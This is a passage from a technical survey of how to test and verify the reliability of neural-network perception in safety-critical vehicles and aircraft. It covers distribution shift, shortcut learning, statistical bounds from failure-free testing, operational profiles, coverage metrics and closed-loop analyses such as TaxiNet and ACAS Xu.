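The error rate is more than three times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones, and even this understates how poorly the network would do on the full Chinese set. Postovan and Erașcu kept only the types of sign that also exist in the German set, 23 of the 62 Belgian types and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones. The network cannot classify the other 43 Chinese types correctly because it has no classes for them.

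In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged sign collections from around the world into more than a million images of 454 sign types, making larger tests on unfamiliar data possible. To test how well a classifier transfers to a new country, they exclude data from that country and the surrounding region during training. CLIP, a network first trained on captioned web images, did well on both the excluded regions and rare signs, but it may have had an advantage because the web contains photographs of foreign road signs.

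### Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. This is useful because new photographs are expensive to collect and label. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. Before plotting, they transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. *R*² measures how well the line fits, and equals 1 when every point is on it.

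| Familiar data | Shifted data | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected version (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New locations, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New locations, no pretraining | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

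Accuracy can drop on shifted data even when the line fits well. If the line passes through the origin with slope 0.7 on probit-scaled axes, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. Improving accuracy on familiar data also improves it on shifted data, but a gap remains.

Miller and colleagues proved that such lines appear in a simple model where each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together or further apart, changes their width and pushes them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the one a given classifier uses to separate the classes, so the push has little effect and the other two changes determine the slope. The argument fails if someone who knows the classifier, such as an attacker, chooses the direction.

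The hospital data show that accuracy on familiar data can be a very poor guide to accuracy on new data, even without an attacker. Among networks with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. A developer who chose a tumour classifier by its accuracy at the familiar hospitals could have picked any of these networks.

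*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. To fit a wrongly labelled photograph, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the class, and relying on those details may cause errors on other images. The paper proved a lower limit on the resulting errors for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks.

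Developers can't know the line for a new condition until someone has tested several networks under that condition on labelled images. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) try to do without the labels. They look at whether a network is confident in its answers and whether those answers are spread over all the classes. One of their most reliable measures, the nuclear norm, combines the two. If the stop-sign classifier is fully confident on 300 frames and gives each of its three answers 100 times, the measure is 1. If it answers "no sign" with full confidence every time, perhaps because fog hides everything, the measure falls to 0.58.

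Most frames on a real road contain no sign, which can lower even a perfect classifier's score. If 294 of 300 frames are empty, three show stop signs and three show speed limits, a perfect, fully confident classifier would get only 0.69. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind can work poorly when some classes are much more common than others. The measure also describes a whole set of frames, so it can't replace a runtime monitor that has to assess each frame as it arrives.

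### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that often appears with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as the snow in pictures of bears. Training reinforces the use of any feature that lowers the loss, so the network can learn to rely on the snow instead of the bear.

Suppose that 97% of the stop signs in a carmaker's photographs stand at junctions, and that 97% of the photographs without a stop sign show no junction. A network that reports a stop sign whenever it detects a junction would be 97% accurate on both the training photographs and test photographs from the same roads, but it would miss every folding stop sign at roadworks away from a junction.

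A corruption test would probably not expose this network's shortcut. Fog and blur make the junction behind the sign harder to see but don't remove it, so the network can still rely on it. In LAION-C's sticker test at the highest strength, stickers cover 92% of the object on average, yet some networks still give the right answer. Li and colleagues think these networks use what remains of the background.

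Networks also take a shortcut by recognising objects more by texture than by shape. To discourage this, developers can add training images repainted in the style of other pictures, which changes the textures but keeps the shapes. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that this training lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, so part of the network's weakness to corruption probably came from relying on texture.

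Shortcuts may also explain the hospital results. A network could learn the colours of one laboratory's stain, which would make it more accurate at familiar hospitals but less accurate at a new one. Miller and colleagues found that varying the training images greatly reduced the spread in accuracy at the new hospital but did not eliminate it. They did not establish the cause, and they suspect that the many near-identical images from each hospital also contribute.

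The background can help a network recognize a sign. Drivers expect stop signs at junctions, which helps them recognize one when a branch covers half of it. But relying on the background becomes dangerous when it outweighs the sign itself. To check for this, a tester needs photographs in which the sign and background don't match, such as a junction without a stop sign and a stop sign on an open road. To choose these photographs, the tester first has to guess which shortcut the network might have learned.

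### Conditions that nobody chose to test

Every test in this section covers only changes that somebody thought of and could produce. ImageNet-C, for example, has three kinds of noise and one kind of fog, but no glare from a low sun. It also applies its corruptions one at a time, whereas a car may encounter rain, darkness and a dirty lens together.

The mCE's weighting of corruptions is also arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequencies, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. ResNet-50's error rate is about 32% for altered brightness and 77% for impulse noise, so its average error in use could be almost anywhere between the two, depending on how often each corruption occurs. To estimate that average, a carmaker would have to measure those frequencies on the roads where its cars drive.

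An average can also hide disastrous performance under one condition. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tests networks that locate objects in a scene, therefore scores each network by its worst result across all the corruptions. A network may still do worse on the road, under conditions that weren't tested.

Synthetic corruptions can help testers choose which photographs to test physically. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen and from prints. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the photographs it had classified correctly by the probability it gave the correct class after software corrupted them. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth, with the lowest probabilities, contained 67% of the failures from the screen and 45% of those from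 prints. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean photographs found 58% and 36%, and picking a fifth at random would find about 20%. The method still missed more than half of the print failures, and it can only rank photographs that the tester already has.

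## How much failure-free testing can show

If a test car drives past 1,000 stop signs and its classifier recognises every one, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A classifier that misses one sign in 5,000 would pass the same test 82% of the time. But a test without failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate.

If the classifier fails on each sign with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of passing *n* signs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. Any classifier with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests. Taking natural logarithms gives

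*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 signs without a miss, the tester can claim a failure rate below 0.3%. To claim less than one miss in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 signs without a miss. This is practical, since 100 cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day would pass that many in 15 days. A single miss raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim then takes 47,000 signs.

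The trials have to be independent, so a hundred frames of one road sign count as roughly one trial. The classifier also has to stay the same throughout, so retraining it restarts the count. Finally, somebody has to notice every failure, which is difficult when the only evidence of one is that the car did nothing.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators use a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures. For that limit, the same formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

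Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system required to have a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Developers normally fix each fault they find, so the failure rate falls during testing, and they can try to extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs ranged from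 45,000 to 680,000 years.

They also considered running three separately written versions and taking a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But independence is hard to show. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a given pair fails together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times as often as independence would predict, but a tester who ran the system for a century would probably never see it happen.

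Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a clean test. For somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 0.1% chance of running another million. It would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have a 50% chance of running another billion without a failure.

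An observer with good reasons for confidence could start from a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that observers usually have such reasons. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, a similar calculation puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 11/12. The 8% chance that the next system will fall short is far too much doubt to support a claim of one in a billion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

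The requirement can still be reasonable despite this argument. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The argument also sets no single limit for every product. In their 2011 retrospective, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them. They pointed out that fast computers now make very long simulated tests possible, although the tester then has to trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

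Cars also accumulate hours much faster than aircraft. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach 3 billion hours in just over eight years. But that record would come too late to justify selling the cars, and it applies only if the manufacturer leaves the classifier unchanged. If a stop-sign classifier has backups, its acceptable failure rate may be much higher than 10⁻⁹, and testing before launch could show that the classifier meets it.

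### Matching the test to actual use

The 3/*n* limit applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in actual use. If *q*(*c*) is the share of use in condition *c* and *e*(*c*) is the error rate there, the overall error rate is

Σ *q*(*c*) · *e*(*c*)

Here is an example for a classifier that reads signs in three kinds of weather:

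| Weather | Error rate | Share of use | Contribution | Share in a snowier region | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 81% | 0.081% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Snow | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.28% | 100% | 1.17% |

Moving nine percentage points of use from clear weather to snow makes errors four times as common, even with the same classifier. A tester who drove only in clear weather would have measured an error rate of 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini write that the reliability of software in general also differs between users, and that they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

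A test that follows the profile gives a fair overall figure but reveals little about rare conditions. Of 1,000 signs, only about ten would be in snow, and ten correct answers rule out only error rates above 26%. The tester could instead take 3,000 signs in each kind of weather. If the classifier makes no errors, its error rate is below 0.1% in each, and therefore below 0.1% for any mixture of the three. (The three limits hold together with about 86% confidence.)

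The National Academies committee recommends something similar for public data sets. Their designers would divide each task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, and developers would then have to keep the risk tolerable over a range of scenario frequencies. For the classifier above, if snow could make up anywhere from 1% to 10% of cases, developers would have to plan for an error rate of 1.17% rather than 0.28%.

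The operational profile also affects which attacks are worth looking for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore the profile are likely to use their testing resources on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

### Adding up small cells

Weather conditions are broad categories, and a classifier may handle one snowy image correctly and fail on a slightly different one. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the same group applied the weighted sum to very small regions of the input space, called cells:

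1. Choose a cell size smaller than the estimated separation between inputs of different classes, so that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points inside it. If it has none, classify random points from the cell and use the network's most common answer. If it has points with different labels, count the whole cell as wrong.
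4. Classify random points from the cell and record the share that the network gets wrong. This is the cell's local unrobustness. (A formal proof can sometimes replace the sampling.)
5. Multiply each cell's frequency by its unrobustness, and add up the products.

The group's main example was a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also tried two other sets of points, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10:

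| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Average weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On the Siemens points, weighting raises the estimate because the network's errors cluster near the class boundary, where points are also common. On MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate by two thirds.

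The estimates for the three sets of points look too low. If the test data represent actual use, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error is a fair estimate of the error rate, yet the weighted figure for the sparse points is almost ten times lower. A likely reason is step 3, which takes the network's own majority answer as the correct label when a cell has no data, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as error-free. This would also explain why the gap is widest for the sparse points and narrowest for the dense ones, since sparse data leave more cells empty.

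The confidence limits are also doubtful. For the Siemens points, Zhao and colleagues report an average of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%. Their formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give an upper limit of about 0.88%. Either the table lists standard deviations as variances or the published limit is too low.

### Why images are harder

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so splitting the range of each value in two would produce 2³⁰⁷² cells, too many to examine. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this smaller space into cells. They examined only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.7 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 cells took about 43 hours of computing.

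Unexamined cells also need an assumed error rate. The cautious choice is to count every input in them as misclassified, but if these cells make up 1% of use, this adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate. No classifier could then meet a target of one error in 10,000.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method by sampling. The extended method draws photographs at random from the data set, estimates how often the network fails on small changes to each, and averages the results, weighting each photograph by its estimated frequency. This avoids checking every cell, but it appears to count frequency twice. If the data set already follows the operational profile, a random draw picks common conditions more often, and the weighting then increases their influence again. In the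 weather example, with each condition as a single cell, the result would be 0.11% instead of 0.28%.

Dong and colleagues' main case study was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training reduced the estimated error rate. They then used a physical ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut its network's average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall, even if it resists small changes to its input better.

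Several of the method's assumptions are hard to defend for images:

- The data follow the operational profile. Developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of each class instead, because they want the network to learn all of them.
- The estimated frequencies are accurate. Even a large collection of photographs is sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, and compression may discard details that affect the classifier.
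- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell. Real images vary through changes in light, angle and distance, which look nothing like independent random changes to each pixel.
- Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues call this hard to justify and keep it mainly because it simplifies the mathematics.

They expect the problems to be easier for self-driving cars, whose developers have recorded millions of miles of driving. Those recordings would help most with the frequencies, but they would not supply correct labels for images that nobody has checked.

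### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A line that no test has run could contain any bug. Code coverage is useless for most neural networks, because every input passes through the same few lines of code.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, defined as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If the tests push four of a network's six neurons above the threshold, coverage is 67%. The 10,000 MNIST test images gave coverage between 57.7% and 83.6% on three networks, which seemed to leave room for better tests.

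Many variants followed. Some divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, and others measure whether the tests produce outputs beyond the range seen in training. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures six of them. One is modelled on modified condition/decision coverage, a strict criterion from aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

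Activating a unit in a neural network is only weakly analogous to running a line of code. A line of code usually has an identifiable purpose, and running it may expose a bug in that line. An image classifier's answer depends on the combined values of thousands of units, so it can be wrong even if earlier tests have activated every unit.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults. They modified two standard attacks, one of them PGD, to raise coverage while searching for images that cause errors, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight image-classification and car-steering networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less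 natural, as 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative.

Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call coverage useless, and the faults they studied were all successful attacks, not errors on ordinary photographs. But other work also casts doubt on coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes: the tests that raised coverage came from searches for adversarial examples, and the search itself probably found the faults.

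Neural Coverage, a newer criterion introduced in 2023, measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, even though they give the tester more information. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, a different order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

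### Choosing which images to label

A test car can easily record millions of frames, but a person has to label each one before a tester can tell whether the classifier was right. Test-input prioritisation ranks unlabelled inputs to put the ones the classifier probably got wrong first.

The simplest rankings use the network's confidence. They work better than rankings based on coverage, but networks can be confidently wrong. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two scores. Both compare the network's internal representation of an image with those of nearby training images in each class. An image is ambiguous if a second class fits it almost as well as the predicted one, as with a sign half hidden by a branch. It is atypical if it is unlike the training images of the predicted class. A folding stop sign that the network confidently calls a speed-limit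 sign might get a low ambiguity score but a high atypicality score.

They tested this method on six image and text tasks, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. Compared with 23 other methods, it gave the best ranking in 14 of the 18 cases and the second-best in the other four.

Such a ranking helps developers find errors to fix, but it makes the labelled images unrepresentative. Suppose 10,000 frames contain 28 errors (0.28%), and the tester labels the 500 highest-ranked frames, which contain 20 of the errors. The error rate among the labelled frames is 4%, which is not a valid estimate of the rate in use. If those 500 frames had contained no errors, the 3/*n* limit would not apply either, because the tester did not draw them at random.

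Random selection with unequal probabilities can both find misclassifications and estimate accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cite a method by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) that favours inputs the network has probably misclassified but still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. To correct for the uneven selection, a suspicious frame that is ten times as likely to be picked as an ordinary one counts one tenth as much in the average. Every frame needs some chance of selection, including those the network classifies with high confidence, or the estimate will leave out any mistakes among them.

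## From classifier errors to accidents

Whether a classifier's errors cause accidents depends largely on how they group together in time and what the car does with each answer.

Suppose the stop-sign car records ten frames of every stop sign while it still has room to brake, and brakes if the classifier reports a stop sign in any of them. Suppose also that the classifier misses the sign in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The car then fails to brake only if the classifier misses the sign in all ten frames, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

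A different classifier might never miss a sign in ordinary light but miss it in every frame when a low sun shines into the lens, which happens on 2% of approaches. The error rate per frame would fall from 5% to 2%, but the car would now run 2% of its stop signs. A car that passes 20 stop signs a day would run one about every two and a half days.

A car that brakes on a single frame will also sometimes brake needlessly. If the classifier wrongly reports a stop sign in 1% of empty frames, again independently, any ten empty frames have a 9.6% chance of making the car brake. If the car brakes only when the classifier reports a stop sign in at least three of the ten frames, that chance falls to about 0.01%, and the 5% classifier still misses only about two signs in a billion. But this rule doesn't prevent the misses caused by glare, because on those approaches the classifier doesn't report a stop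 sign in any frame.

In practice, a classifier's errors are rarely independent from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than five metres in ten frames. The light, the angle and the dirt on the lens hardly change over that distance, so a classifier that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. To find out how often the car would miss a sign, a tester has to record whole approaches to signs and count those in which the classifier gets too few frames right.

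### Which errors lead to collisions

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another and found that collisions depended on how missed detections were grouped in time, as well as on how many there were. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car detected the vehicle ahead more often, up to a detection rate of about 75%, above which better detection made no difference. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

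*PEM* (2023) argues that no single perception score can suit every car, because driving styles differ in what they need from perception. A car that keeps a long following distance can tolerate a lapse in detection that would make a tailgating car crash. Some researchers therefore score a detector by its effect on the car's plans. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes measures of this kind, which start from the plan the car would make if it knew the true position of every object.

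A series of errors can also create a hazard, even if each error looks harmless alone. *The missing link* (2021) describes a car waiting to turn left across traffic. If the car repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, it will calculate the wrong speed and may turn in front of that vehicle. The paper proposes bounding the probability of such a sequence with a formula based on the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions. For missing a stop sign in all of ten frames, it would be *p*¹⁰ in ordinary light, where *p* is the miss rate per frame, and *p* in glare that lasts for the whole approach.

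In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of different errors directly. Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars drove through on the cross street. They altered the list of objects that the perception software passed to the driving software, but not the camera images. They ran 9,661 crossings with errors and 8,695 without.

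| Error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| A car goes undetected | 5.20 times |
| A whole sector is blank | 4.92 times |
| All directions are off by some angle | 2.52 times |
| A car appears that is not there | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| Positions are shifted | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

The effects behind these averages varied widely. When the software hid or invented the first car on the cross street, the odds of a collision rose about sixfold. When it did the same with the third car, the odds fell to a quarter of their normal value. Turning every direction 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while the same turn to the left had no significant effect. The left and right errors would count equally in a standard accuracy score.

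Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the speed and direction of the traffic, so the numbers would change at another junction. About 1% of crossings ended in a collision even without added errors. The simulated car therefore had problems other than those errors.

### From a confusion matrix to a system probability

A confusion matrix lists how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how to turn one into the probability that a whole system meets a requirement. They use a deliberately poor classifier that reports what is standing on the pavement ahead of a car:

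| Classifier's answer | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "Object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "Empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road has 65 cells, and the pavement is next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop in cell 56; otherwise, it must not stop in that cell. In each time step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed and can then change its speed by at most one.

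The car's controller treats every answer as true. After "pedestrian", it follows a plan that provably stops the car in cell 56 as long as the answers are right. After "object", it slows down to a speed of 1, and after "empty", it accelerates towards its top speed. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Fix the truth, for example that a pedestrian is present.
2. Take one state of the car, meaning a cell and a speed.
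3. For each of the three possible answers, look up what the controller does and which state the car reaches one step later.
4. Give that move the probability of the answer in the confusion matrix. If two answers lead to the same state, add their probabilities.
5. Do the same for every other state. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to each of the others.
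6. Add up the probabilities of all the paths through the chain that meet the requirement. Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this automatically, even for chains with billions of states.

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at a speed of 10 can stop in cell 56 only by slowing down at every step, since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. For the first nine steps, both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, so each step goes well with probability 12/15. In the last step, only "pedestrian" makes it stop, with probability 10/15. The probability that the car stops for the pedestrian is

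(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

(The paper prints 0.895, which is a slip of the decimal point.)

The classifier recognises a pedestrian 67% of the time, but the car stops for only 9% of pedestrians. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop within a single step, so only the classifier's last output matters, and the car should stop for 67% of pedestrians. Lowering the top speed to 1 therefore makes the car more than seven times as likely to stop, without any change to the classifier.

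The method also shows the tradeoff in tuning the classifier. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the classifier reports, and precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Developers can usually raise one only by lowering the other. When Badithela and colleagues chose high recall, the car stopped for more pedestrians but also made more unnecessary stops. Neither high recall nor high precision met all the requirements, and an engineer has to weigh the risk of missing a pedestrian against the risk of stopping unnecessarily.

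The main weakness is that the chain draws a new answer from the confusion matrix at every step, as if errors were independent. If the classifier gave the same answer about a given pedestrian all the way along the road, the fast car would stop for 67% of pedestrians rather than 9%. Persistent errors help this car because it needs ten good answers in a row, but they harm the stop-sign car, which needs only one. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the controller.

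### Steering an aircraft by camera

In many systems, a classifier's error changes its next input. The classifier's output changes what the system does, which changes what the camera records next. This arrangement is called a closed loop.

In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, for example, a network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, by straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

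A direct proof would need a mathematical model of every image that the camera could record. They avoided this by replacing the camera and the network with confusion matrices. They sorted the network's estimates into five positions and three headings, which turned it into a classifier, and ran it on 11,108 images. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
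|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead. The network often misclassifies its heading as left, and the controller then turns it to the right. Including errors in position, the aircraft has a 61% chance of keeping straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. After a mistaken right turn, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and exceeding the 35-degree limit. The probability of exceeding the limit after two decisions is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. A mistaken left turn is much less dangerous, because the network correctly classifies a left heading 96% of the time and the controller then corrects the heading. For longer runs, the researchers used a model checker, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30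 steps.

Their data also show how errors can build up in a closed loop. An error moves the aircraft off the centre line, where the next error is more likely. The network reports the position correctly for 84% of images taken on the line, but for only 25% of those taken far to the left and 36% of those taken far to the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because most training images came from aircraft following the line. The average accuracy over all the images hides the difference between positions, because it depends on how many images come from each one.

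*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) isolates the failures caused by the neural network by comparing the taxiing system with one that has perfect perception. Most of these failures occurred near the edges of the runway. The set of safe starting positions was symmetrical around the centre line with perfect perception but lopsided with the network.

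Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in use have the same distribution as the test images and that this never changes. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, checked what happens without this assumption by dividing TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network identified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability of straying too far from the line within 40 time steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

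| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random in every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses one confusion matrix for all the images. This assumes that the lighting can switch between day and night from one image to the next, which no real aircraft encounters. The figure is ten times too high for an airport that uses the system only in bright light, and far too low for one that uses it in the dark.

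Often nobody knows in advance in which order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore proved a rule that covers every order. Suppose that in each condition, an aircraft from a permitted set of starting states fails with a probability of at most ε, and otherwise ends in a permitted state again. Then *k* stretches in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is 1%, the bound for ten stretches is 9.6%. The true probability may be much lower, since the rule assumes the worst condition every time.

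They also analysed a simulated racing car that steers by laser measurements. Its worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% on a clockwise track with four right-hand bends and 33.8% on an anticlockwise track with four left-hand bends. Its developers could reasonably let it drive on clockwise tracks and keep it off anticlockwise ones until they had improved it.

Replacing a network with a table of error rates works for networks of any size, but the accuracy of the result depends on the images used to estimate those rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but could do so for only four time steps within a two-hour limit. The intervals also cover only the error from having too few images, not from having unrepresentative ones.

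### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

Researchers can analyse a network itself in a closed loop if it has only a few inputs, as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks do. Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern open-loop properties, which cover a single run of a network. For example, one property requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

A network can have this property and still cause a crash, because the turn may come too late or a later command may reverse it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore tested whether the system keeps aircraft apart. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every command at once, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet of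 the intruder horizontally with no vertical separation left.

They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and last command. This gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the two aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and run the networks at each grid point. Keep only the points where the networks would have given the command that led to the collision.
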